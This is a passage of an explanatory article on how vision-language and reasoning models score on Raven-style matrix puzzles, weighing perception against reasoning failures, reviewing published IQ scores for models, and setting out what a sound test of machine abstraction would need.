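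In one task, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The colours had an order only because the text version wrote them as numbers, and the same is true of the outlines in the number pairs.

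*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) checked for such rules by using ten new grids per task instead of one or a few. The researchers wrote a generator for 1,600 new tasks and tested open models small enough for others to run. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. Some failures may be slips in drawing a large grid, and the models were well behind GPT-6. Still, a model can often get one grid right without a rule that works for the rest. A matrix has only one missing cell, so a right answer is weaker evidence that the solver has found the rule.

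## What changes when a model must read the picture?

When a matrix is written as number pairs, the solver is given the outline and the number of dots in every cell. A vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, has to read these from the picture before it can look for a rule, and it can misread any of them.

Small reading errors add up quickly. Suppose a model reads one attribute of one cell correctly 95% of the time. A three-by-three matrix shows eight cells, so if only one attribute matters, the model reads all eight correctly 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time. The outline-and-dots problem has two attributes, so the model must make 16 readings, and its chance of getting them all right falls to 44%.

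| Accuracy of each reading | One attribute (8 readings) | Two attributes (16) | Three attributes (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 79% |

The table assumes that mistakes are independent and that any mistake makes the answer wrong, and neither is quite true. A model that takes every pentagon for a hexagon can still find the rule, and it can pick the right option if it misreads the options in the same way. A solver that already knows both rules needs only the two cells in the last row, which take four readings, and all four are right 81% of the time. PrAE could be nearly certain of the answer when it was less sure of each reading, because it kept the probabilities. A model that first describes the matrix in words loses this information, since it writes "three dots" whether it is sure or guessing.

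The table also leaves out the answer choices. A solver that has derived the correct answer, a square with five dots, must still tell it apart from the choice with four.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Early vision-language models did very badly. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them from 2024, on adapted parts of the Wechsler scales, and trained clinical psychologists scored the answers. On the matrix subtest, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus got the lowest mark, below about 99.9% of people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at about the 25th percentile. All six models scored above 99.9% of people at repeating strings of digits.

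According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (not the makers of RAVEN) tried step-by-step prompting and worked examples in a 2024 study of Raven-style problems, but neither overcame the models' limits in perception.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a new test with 45 pattern problems, because a test on which nearly everyone gets the lowest mark can't show progress. Some problems use familiar progressions, and others use doubling, Fibonacci numbers or rotations in several steps. Each problem has five options, so guessing scores 20% on average. In May 2026 they reported scores for six Gemini models, listed here from oldest to newest. The last two columns come from another of their tests, in which the solver works out which shapes would balance a set of scales. One version describes the scales in words and the other shows them in a picture.

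| Model | Pattern problems | 95% interval | Scales in words | Scales in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.9% | 18–42% | 46.2% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.6% | 22–51% | 61.5% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3% | 38–69% | 87.2% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 47–76% | 89.7% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.4% | 71–93% | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 67–89% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

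The first model got 13 problems right, compared with nine expected from guessing. The drop at the end is only two problems, too few to be meaningful.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues argue that the models have an architectural bias towards language, and that bigger models and better training may not be enough to overcome it. Their main evidence is the gap between the two versions of the scales test. That gap was 33 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 problems right in each version. A limit built into the architecture shouldn't disappear within a few generations of Gemini unless Google changed the architecture. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also suggest that the training data had too few suitable pictures, which fits the improvement better.

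A harder test could reopen the gap, since scores on both versions are now close to the maximum. The models also improved more slowly at spotting what is missing from a drawing or photograph, from 53.1% to 79.6%. But that task depends on knowing what ordinary things look like, which matters little for matrices.

### Lower scores on RAVEN's pictures

Two months earlier, Haznitrama and colleagues had reported much lower scores. They tested ten models on 140 RAVEN images, 20 from each of the seven arrangements, and on 200 text problems. All scores below are for eight-option multiple choice.

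| Model | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.3% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.0% | 58.5% |
| GLM 4.6V | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 27.9% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.7% | 56.0% |
| o4-mini | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.6% | 52.5% |
| GLM 4.5V | 12.8% | 3.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 8.6% | 69.0% |
| Chance level | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The college students in the RAVEN study got 84.4% on this kind of picture. Seven of the ten models did much better on text, but the difference between the columns doesn't measure how much reading a picture lowers a model's score, because the two sets contain different problems. In the text set, a rule might be that every string in a column has an even number of vowels, or that the strings get longer along a row. People did worse on the text problems than on RAVEN's pictures, so reading the pictures may lower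 the models' scores more than the table suggests.

Another test in the same study, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, allows a fairer comparison. The player matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, is told only whether the match was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the same task with the cards described in words or shown as pictures, and scored how quickly the player found each rule.

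| Solver | Cards in words | Cards in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Eleven people | 0.82 | 0.79 |

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude could therefore read a card with a few coloured shapes about as well as a description of it. The two weaker models had trouble even with these cards. A RAVEN problem shows the model 16 figures, many of which differ only slightly in size or shade.

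Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was about 30% on the three-by-three grids, 29% on problems with one element in the centre and 17% on those with two elements side by side. If misreadings simply added up, the models would have done worst on the grids, which have the most elements. The students had found the grids hardest and a single element easiest. Each average covers 200 answers, but only 20 different problems.

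One possible reason is that two elements side by side each follow their own rules, so the solver has to track more rules and compare left elements only with left ones and right elements only with right ones. With a grid, a model may also be able to reject some options from a rough impression, such as how full the grid is, without reading every element.

Haznitrama and colleagues also went through the models' reasoning and found several kinds of error:

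- **Seeing things that aren't there.** On one three-by-three grid with a simple pattern, GPT-5 described a row in which the first cell had every position filled and the second emphasised the corners, and then proposed that the two combined.
- **Finding numbers that don't matter.** In a text problem whose rule concerned types of character, Gemini 3 Pro counted 6, 10 and 13 characters in one row and 6, 9 and 12 in the next, and took this for a progression.
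- **Satisfying the wrong rule.** GPT-5 concluded that a missing string needed six vowels and wrote one that had six. The real rule was five lower-case vowels, and the string had four.

The last two involve no picture, so at least some of the failures come from reasoning.

### Why the two studies disagree

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.0% on the pattern problems in one study, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.0% on the RAVEN problems in the other. The pattern problems had five options and the RAVEN problems had eight, but that difference explains little of the gap. A solver that knows some answers and guesses the rest would need to know 75% of the answers to score 80% on the pattern problems, and 31% to score 40% on the RAVEN problems.

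Chance doesn't explain the difference either. Haznitrama and colleagues ran the image problems only once, but there were 140 of them, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of about eight points. Even the top of that range, about 48%, is well below the lower end of the interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Thinking time probably matters more for the other models. Gemini 3 Pro ran at its high setting, and the prompt allowed up to 60,000 tokens of reasoning. GPT-5 ran at medium effort, so more effort might have raised its score of 27.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast ran without step-by-step reasoning because they otherwise used up their output limits before answering.

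The problems themselves are the most likely cause. RAVEN's wrong options differ from the right answer in a single attribute, so misjudging one size or shade can lead to the wrong choice. The model also had to make out all 16 figures in one image. Prior exposure would, if anything, have raised its RAVEN score, because RAVEN has been public since 2019 and the pattern problems were new. It is hard to say how good 80% is, because Galatzer-Levy and colleagues compared the models' scores on the pattern test with each other and not with people's.

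### Misreading, mismatching or missing the rule

A wrong answer can come from misreading a figure, attaching an attribute to the wrong element, or failing to find the rule. All three can lead to the same wrong option, so researchers can't tell them apart from the score alone, but they have several other ways to try.

If models fail because they misread the pictures, they should do much better when given a correct description instead. In early 2025, o3-mini solved 86.6% of I-RAVEN problems written as numbers, with one element per cell. Its successor, o4-mini, solved five of 20 RAVEN problems shown as pictures, with one element in the centre. The two sets have different wrong answer choices, and 20 problems is a small sample, but the gap is far too big for either to explain.

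That still doesn't prove that o4-mini misread the figures. When the matrix is written as numbers, the model no longer has to read the figures or work out which parts of them correspond, and either step could be the difficult one.

MARVEL, a set of 770 puzzles from 2024, asks models what is in a picture as well as which option completes it. Some models gave the right answer to a puzzle after failing the question about what it showed, so a right answer can come from a guess or a shortcut.

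*StemBind* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with 2,298 puzzles. For each puzzle, it asks several questions about the figures, one about the rule, and the original puzzle. Half of the puzzles require finding a rule, and the other half involve tasks such as paper folding and mental rotation, so not all of them are matrices. The table gives June 2026 results for five of the 24 models, which answered without extended reasoning.

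| Model | Questions about the figures | Questions about the rule | Whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 60.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.8% | 56.2% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 24.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72.9% | 65.4% | 41.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 67.5% | 33.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had got 80.0% on the pattern problems a month earlier, which is more evidence that scores depend heavily on the problems.

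Of the 24 models, 22 did better on the question about the rule than on the whole puzzle. He and colleagues then looked at puzzles where open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families had correctly answered the question about the rule and every question about the figures. The models still got 51.2% of these puzzles wrong. Some models may have picked the right rule by elimination, but the error rate was still 48% when He and colleagues counted only cases where the model had stated the rule correctly itself.

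They conclude that the main problem is "binding", which means connecting a known rule to the right figure. For example, a model might know that an object moves one place along in each cell, yet choose an option with the object in the wrong place. But picking a rule stated in words may simply be easier than picking one of several similar pictures. A model that has read the matrix correctly can still misread the options.

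**Supplying one step at a time.** He and colleagues tested seven Qwen3.5 models by adding checked information to the picture in four stages, based on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's account of how people solve analogies:

1. A correct description of the figures *lowered* every model's score, by between 0.5 and 9.5 points. An irrelevant description lowered scores too, so the extra text itself may have got in the way.
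2. They then added the rules.
3. Adding how the parts line up across the cells gave the largest gain, 10.9 points on average over the stage before.
4. Adding a description of the missing figure brought the scores to between 10.1 and 26.3 points above those with the picture alone.

The third stage is close to correspondence finding, which the number pairs leave out. This fits the binding account and may be one reason why matrices written as numbers are so much easier for models. But the pattern doesn't hold for every model, since the larger Gemma 4 models gained most from being given the rules.

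The fourth-stage results again suggest that the models have trouble with perception, because they still made many mistakes when they had a correct description of the missing figure and only had to find the option that matched it. The best of the seven models had scored 41.3% with the picture alone, so even with the largest gain, none can have scored more than about 68%.

If models fail because they search badly for rules, telling them which rules to look for should help. Haznitrama and colleagues added a list of common rule types to the prompt, such as constant, progression and distribution of three values, and found no significant change in performance on images or text. They take this as a sign that the difficulty lies in abstract reasoning. On images, the result would be the same if the models had misread the figures, because a list of rules doesn't help a model that has the wrong attributes.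 On text, the result suggests that models need more than the names of the rules.

A model could also receive each cell and option as a separate image. Scores should rise if models fail because the figures are small and crowded, or because they mix up elements from neighbouring cells. Scores should hardly change if models read the figures well but can't find the rule. A rise alone wouldn't show which of the two reading problems was responsible, so a researcher would also need to ask the model what each cell contains.

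One explanation probably doesn't hold for all models. *Perception or Reasoning?* (October 2026) estimates how many of a model's failures would be fixed by better perception or by better reasoning, on 17 general tests of vision-language models. On one of these tests, two Qwen models would gain more from better reasoning, while Gemma 3 27B would gain much more from better perception. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, all four models would gain more from better perception, even though the test is meant to measure reasoning. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports a general gap in the same direction, with models doing about 20% better on questions about the textual steps of a solution than on questions about the visual ones.

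### Does more thinking help?

Extended reasoning helps language models with many kinds of problem, but it lowered their scores on these puzzles when He and colleagues ran ten models with and without it. Nine of the ten read the figures slightly better with it, but all ten did worse on both the rule and the whole puzzle. On whole puzzles, GPT-5.4's score fell by 4.6 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 7.2.

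To find out why, they labelled the first decisive error in the models' written reasoning on 180 puzzles. Models stated the right rule but applied it to the wrong figure in 22.4 of every 100 puzzles, up from 13.8. These errors were twice as common in the longest third of the reasoning texts as in the shortest third. Length may not be the cause, because models probably write more about puzzles that are harder for them.

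Haznitrama and colleagues' models, by contrast, seemed to benefit from working through the images step by step. The two studies used different puzzles and models, so extended reasoning may help a model read a matrix but hurt some later steps. The results in the study by He and colleagues fit this, since only reading improved.

### Fine-tuning small models

Another approach is to fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of a particular task. In *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026) tried this in November with visual puzzles in Turkish, some of which are matrices. One set came from preparation material for BİLSEM, Turkey's centres for gifted pupils, and the other three were translated from English. Each problem was a single image containing the question, the figures and the options.

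Many of the problems came without worked solutions, so Sule and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the missing solutions. The prompt included the right answer, so these solutions explain a known answer rather than show how a solver found it. The best result came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, after training on two of the sets, PuzzleVQA and MM-IQ.

| Test problems | Before training | After training |
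|---|---|---|
| PuzzleVQA | 34.0% | 72.0% |
| BİLSEM | 24.0% | 26.7% |
| Visual Puzzles | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Average of these three | 24.7% | 40.2% |

Sule and colleagues report that accuracy nearly doubled, from 24.7% to 48.8%, and take this as evidence that models can really learn logical deduction. But only the 24.7% is a plain average of the three scores in the table, so the two figures seem to weight the test problems differently. The plain average rose from 24.7% to 40.2%.

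Most of that rise comes from PuzzleVQA, a set the model had trained on. It gained 2.7 points on BİLSEM and 6 on Visual Puzzles, whose problems were unlike its training data. The networks trained on matrices from scratch showed the same pattern. Larger models did better without any of this training. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.0% and GPT-5.2 got 51.0%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the worked solutions. When Sule and colleagues added solutions from a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, accuracy fell to 32.3%, and the fine-tuned model gave no answer to 42% of the problems. About half of its outputs repeated themselves. In one, it found that the numbers in some overlapping circles add up to ten, then repeated this until it ran out of space. Training on several different solutions to each problem, after removing those with wrong answers, cut the empty answers to about 6% and brought accuracy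 back to 40.5%.

Sule and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cao and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on Raven-like questions left its general abilities intact.

### The newest models

The most recent models with scores on these picture tests are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from the first half of 2026. The strongest models of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, seem to have no published matrix scores. Pattern scores rose by about 50 points between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so older results are a poor guide to what the December models can do.

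The closest evidence is an IQ test that the website Tracking AI runs with unpublished questions. The Taiwanese news report *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (ETtoday, July 2026) gives GPT-5.6 a score of 136, and the version that worked from images did as well as the others. On that test, at least, having to read the pictures no longer seems to lower GPT-5.6's score.

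## What does a score on the test say about a machine?

Tracking AI gave GPT-5.6 an IQ of 136, which would put a person ahead of about 99% of the population. IQ expresses a person's rank among other people, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Psychologists worked out how to convert right answers into ranks by testing people, so it isn't obvious what the number means for a machine.

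### How a human score gets its meaning

Suppose someone solves 50 of the 60 problems in Raven's Standard form. Whether that is a good result depends on how other people of the same age do, so publishers test a large sample and use the results as norms.

A person's rank on puzzles about shapes is interesting mainly because people who do well on them are usually good at other things too. Psychologists check this as part of validating a test. Yang and Kunda explain that the right check depends on the test's purpose. Scores on a recruitment test should correlate with later job performance, while scores on a general intelligence test should correlate with scores on other ability tests.

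The score also has to come from somebody who hasn't studied this type of problem, because coaching can raise the score without changing the person's ability.

There is much less evidence about what a model's score means than about what a person's score means. A model's number of right answers can be matched to a human percentile, but the match shows only that a person at that percentile would have got as many right.

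In the early models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested, matrix scores clearly weren't linked to other abilities in the way they are in people. The models were excellent at repeating digits and mostly very poor at matrices. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, an early ChatGPT got the maximum score on two of the verbal subtests. Newer models have improved on many tests at once, so matrix scores may well correlate with other scores across models. But that could simply mean that newer models are better at most things, and it wouldn't show that one ability lies behind all the scores. Even for people, the cause of the correlations is disputed.

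Training also prepares models for the test. The networks trained on RAVEN were given 42,000 matrices, and the training data for language models almost certainly includes explanations of Raven's test that list its rules.

### Does solving the puzzles count by itself?

Yang and Kunda argue that researchers who give matrices to machines mostly misuse the test. Psychologists use the word "intelligence" for whatever makes people's results on many tasks correlate, and a machine may solve matrices for some other reason. Researchers would have to show that the same or an equivalent mechanism is at work before calling the machine's ability "intelligence".

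Yang and Kunda also reject the narrower claim that a program solves matrices better than people do, even if no one calls the program intelligent. They argue that the comparison is unfair because the program has trained on similar problems and the people haven't. Solving matrices also isn't useful in itself, since the test's designers kept the problems remote from everyday life so that experience wouldn't help.

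Yang and Kunda's own proposal goes back to the origin of intelligence tests. The French education ministry hired the psychologist Alfred Binet to find children who would struggle in school, so his test measured how well a child could learn compared with others of the same age. For a machine, Yang and Kunda say, the equivalent of one test problem is therefore a whole learning task, such as training on small shapes and then solving matrices with large ones. Some learning tasks are harder than others, so a series of them could be ordered by difficulty, as Raven's problems are. In such a series, the Wild Relation Network would pass tasks where the new values lie between familiar ones and fail tasks where they lie outside the familiar range.

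This is a strong argument against the scores of networks trained on matrices, which often fell sharply when the problems changed. It applies less well to language models. Nobody built GPT-3 to solve matrices, and people use it for many other things, so its value doesn't depend on solving puzzles.

The opposing view is that solving new matrices is evidence of finding rules, whether a person or a machine solves them. Suppose a solver gets 15 out of 20 new matrices right, each with eight options that don't hint at the answer. The chance of guessing at least 15 correctly is about one in four billion, so the solver must have used the pattern in the matrix. How it did so may not matter, just as a calculator adds even though it doesn't add the way a person does.

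François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, made a similar case about OpenAI's o3. An early version of o3 got 87.5% on 100 unpublished tasks. Chollet told Sherwood News that OpenAI's earlier GPT models had scored near zero, and that o3 could adapt to novelty, at least in the simple setting of ARC-AGI. The earlier models had also memorised an enormous amount, so memory alone does not explain the difference well.

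BETTERAVEN shows the limit of this view, because it solved nearly all of its problems with rules its designers had given it. A right answer on a new matrix shows that the solver used the right rule. It doesn't show whether the solver found the rule or already had it. Both sides could accept this, but they disagree about what else the score predicts, which depends on what the solver had learned before the test.

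### What rising human scores mean

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people's scores. The political scientist James Flynn reported in 1987 that average IQ scores had risen by 5 to 25 points in a generation in 14 countries. Some of the largest gains were on tests like Raven's. Young Dutch men taking a military test based on Raven's matrices gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982.

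If the Dutch gain were a gain in intelligence, the average conscript of 1952 would rank below about 90% of the conscripts of 1982, and about fifty times as many people would have reached the 1952 standard for an IQ of 150. Flynn argued that people could not have missed such a change, and concluded that the tests measure a kind of abstract problem solving only weakly linked to intelligence.

Others think that the ability itself improved. Yang and Kunda, drawing on a review from 2000, say that television, computer games and changes in schooling don't explain the rise, because they didn't change in step with the scores. Height, birth weight and infant mortality did, which suggests that better food and medical care caused the rise. This evidence is only a correlation, and many things improved during the twentieth century.

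Whoever is right, a test can rank people sensibly within one generation and still give misleading comparisons between generations. A language model differs from the people whose scores set the norms far more than a conscript of 1952 differed from one of 1982. Models' scores have also risen much faster than people's ever did.

### The IQ scores published for models

Tracking AI's founder, Maxim Lott, began with the Mensa Norway test, a public online test of 35 matrix-style questions. GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly but misread the pictures. To test its reasoning separately from its vision, Lott rewrote every question in words, precisely enough for a blind person to draw the figures. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott reports that GPT-4 then got 13 of the 35 right on average over two attempts, which converts to an IQ of 85.

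OpenAI's o1 later got 25 questions right, a better score than about nine in ten people would get, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Lott also wrote new questions and kept them offline, in case the public ones had been in the models' training data. On the new questions, o1 still scored well above other models.

The site now reports scores on both tests, for versions of the models that work from text and versions that work from images. Each score is the average of a model's last seven attempts. The April 2025 figures below come from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, the GPT-5.4 Pro score from its *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*, and the July 2026 figures from ETtoday.

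| Model | When | Public test | Unpublished test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from text | March 2024 | 85 | – |
| GPT-4o | April 2025 | 95 | 64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 106 | 97 |
| o1 Pro, from text | April 2025 | 122 | 107 |
| o1 Pro, from images | April 2025 | 86 | 97 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 136 | 116 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | 150 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | – | 130 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | – | 136 |

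GPT-5.6 was the first model to pass 130 on the unpublished test, matching the score o3 had reached on the public test 15 months earlier.

A difference of a few IQ points means little, because each extra right answer on the public test adds nearly three. Thirteen right answers give an IQ of 85, and 25 give about 119. GPT-5.4 Pro's 14-point lead over o3 is only about five questions. If the scale continues evenly, all 35 right would give about 147, so GPT-5.4 Pro is probably at or near the top of the test, where the test can't measure further improvement.

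### Why the public and unpublished scores differ

The obvious explanation for o3's 20-point gap is that the public questions were in its training data, since both the questions and discussions of them are online. A model may also do well on a question that wasn't in its training data if many similar ones were. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval". Keeping questions unpublished doesn't prevent it, because new matrices usually follow the same rules as old ones.

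The unpublished questions may also be harder, as CryptoSlate says they are. Norms are supposed to correct for difficulty, since a harder test is harder for people too. But good norms require many people to take the test, which is difficult to arrange while keeping the questions secret. Tracking AI also has not explained how it converts right answers into IQ.

The other models' scores suggest that neither explanation is enough. If the unpublished test were harder by a fixed amount, every model would lose about the same number of points, but Llama 4 Maverick lost 9 and GPT-4o lost 31. If exposure were the whole explanation, o1 Pro should have done better on the public test whether it received the questions as text or as images. It scored 15 points lower on the unpublished test with text, but 11 points higher with images. A model might fail to recognise a familiar question in a picture, or the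 public test's pictures might be harder to read. Some of the variation could also be chance, which is hard to judge because the site published no margins of error.

Even the unpublished questions may not stay unseen, because testing a commercial model normally means sending them to the company that runs it. Whether any company has trained on them is unknown.

### Why an IQ is hard to interpret for a model

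GPT-4o scored 64 on the unpublished test, which is as far below the average of 100 as o3's 136 on the public test is above it. A person who scored 64 would rank below about 99% of people and would probably need help with many everyday tasks, but GPT-4o could write essays and computer code. Since 64 describes GPT-4o so poorly, there is no good reason to take 136 to mean that o3 has the abilities of a gifted person.

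A person's score helps predict their other abilities because people's abilities tend to go together. Models' abilities are more uneven, or "jagged". *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes how several models became much less accurate on a simple sum about kiwis when it included the irrelevant remark that five of them were rather small.

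People also take the Mensa Norway test under different conditions, working from pictures with a time limit. When a model gets the questions in words, someone else has already interpreted the figures for it, so the human norms are for a different task.

Even for people, high scores on online tests are unreliable. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*, scores on one online test had a .6 correlation with self-reported IQs from earlier tests when those IQs were below 140, but no correlation above 140. Exaggerated self-reports could explain part of this, and a narrow range of scores also weakens a correlation. Still, the result is another reason to give little weight to the difference between 136 and 150.

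### Testing machines like babies and animals

Mitchell, who worked on both the study that moved the gap in digit matrices and the ConceptARC study, thinks that better methods already exist in psychology. Researchers who study babies and animals can't assume that a right answer has the same cause as it would in an adult. In 2026, Mitchell proposed six principles for testing AI based on their work:

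1. Watch for the habit of attributing human qualities to anything that behaves a little like a person.
2. Look for other explanations of a success, and design control experiments to test them.
3. Vary the problems to find out whether the ability survives.
4. Ask how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate what a system can do from what a particular test lets it show.
6. Study the mistakes, and publish results that disappoint.

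Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important, and illustrates it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* with Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission concluded in 1904 that the ability was real, but the psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. The horse had been reading people's faces to know when to stop. Similarly, it took a control experiment to show that the networks were solving RAVEN from the answer options alone.

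Control experiments can take years to settle a question. In 2007, psychologists reported that babies who watched one puppet help a climbing puppet up a hill and another push it down preferred the helper. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only when it had help. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The original team replied with new experiments, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no preference either. Mitchell says that such exchanges are rare in AI, where reviewers tend to dismiss repeated experiments as lacking novelty.

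The fifth principle can work in a model's favour, because a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the ability is missing. Babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and the psychologist Jean Piaget took this to mean that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers argued that they may know but forget, or may not yet be able to coordinate the search. In the ConceptARC study, models working from pictures sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size, so a score that counts only right grids wouldn't show that they had found the rule.

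Critics often object, with some reason, that the models in such studies are out of date by the time the results appear. GPT-5.4, for example, does very well on scrambled alphabets like those GPT-4 failed on. But the objection applies only to the old results, since the same methods would work just as well on the newest models. Mitchell still held in August 2026 that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

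### What a sound test would need

The problems and some of the rules would have to be new. For example, the number of dots in each cell could equal the number of corners of the outline in the cell before it. The usual list of rules doesn't cover this, but a person could work it out. Comparing a model's scores on matrices with familiar and unfamiliar rules would show how much it relies on rules it already has. Problem writers would also need to replace the questions regularly, because each one stops being secret once a company's model has received it.

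The solver should produce the missing figure without any options, and a program should check whether the figure obeys the rules.

Each matrix should appear in several formats, such as a single picture, separate pictures of the cells, and numbers, with the gap in different places. The rules stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the format. If a test offers answer options, their order should vary too. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which changing only the order of the options affected their scores.

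The solver should also state the rule. In the ConceptARC study, when models produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules didn't fit the examples at all. The stated rule nearly always matched the grid the model had drawn, right or wrong, which suggests that the models didn't make up the rule afterwards.

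But requiring the intended rule is a demanding standard, because a solver may find a different rule that also fits every example. A fairer check would be to give the solver more matrices on which the two rules lead to different answers. Explaining aloud also made people worse at some of Raven's problems, so the explanation should come after the answer.

People should take the same test as the machine under the same conditions, with the same instructions, practice problems and formats. In the ConceptARC study, people saw coloured grids while the models scored best when the grids were given as digits, so the format could explain part of the difference in scores.

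Some researchers doubt that AI should be measured against people. A *Science* article from August 2026, which CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises, calls for a rethink of how people judge progress in AI, because the old focus on human-like intelligence still shapes the debate. Human participants would still be useful as a control. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap in digit matrices, people's scores stayed steady, which showed that the models hadn't failed simply because the new problems were harder.

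Finally, the test needs enough problems to give a precise score. A solver that gets 80% right on 35 problems has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 200 problems the margin is between five and six points, and halving that would take 800.
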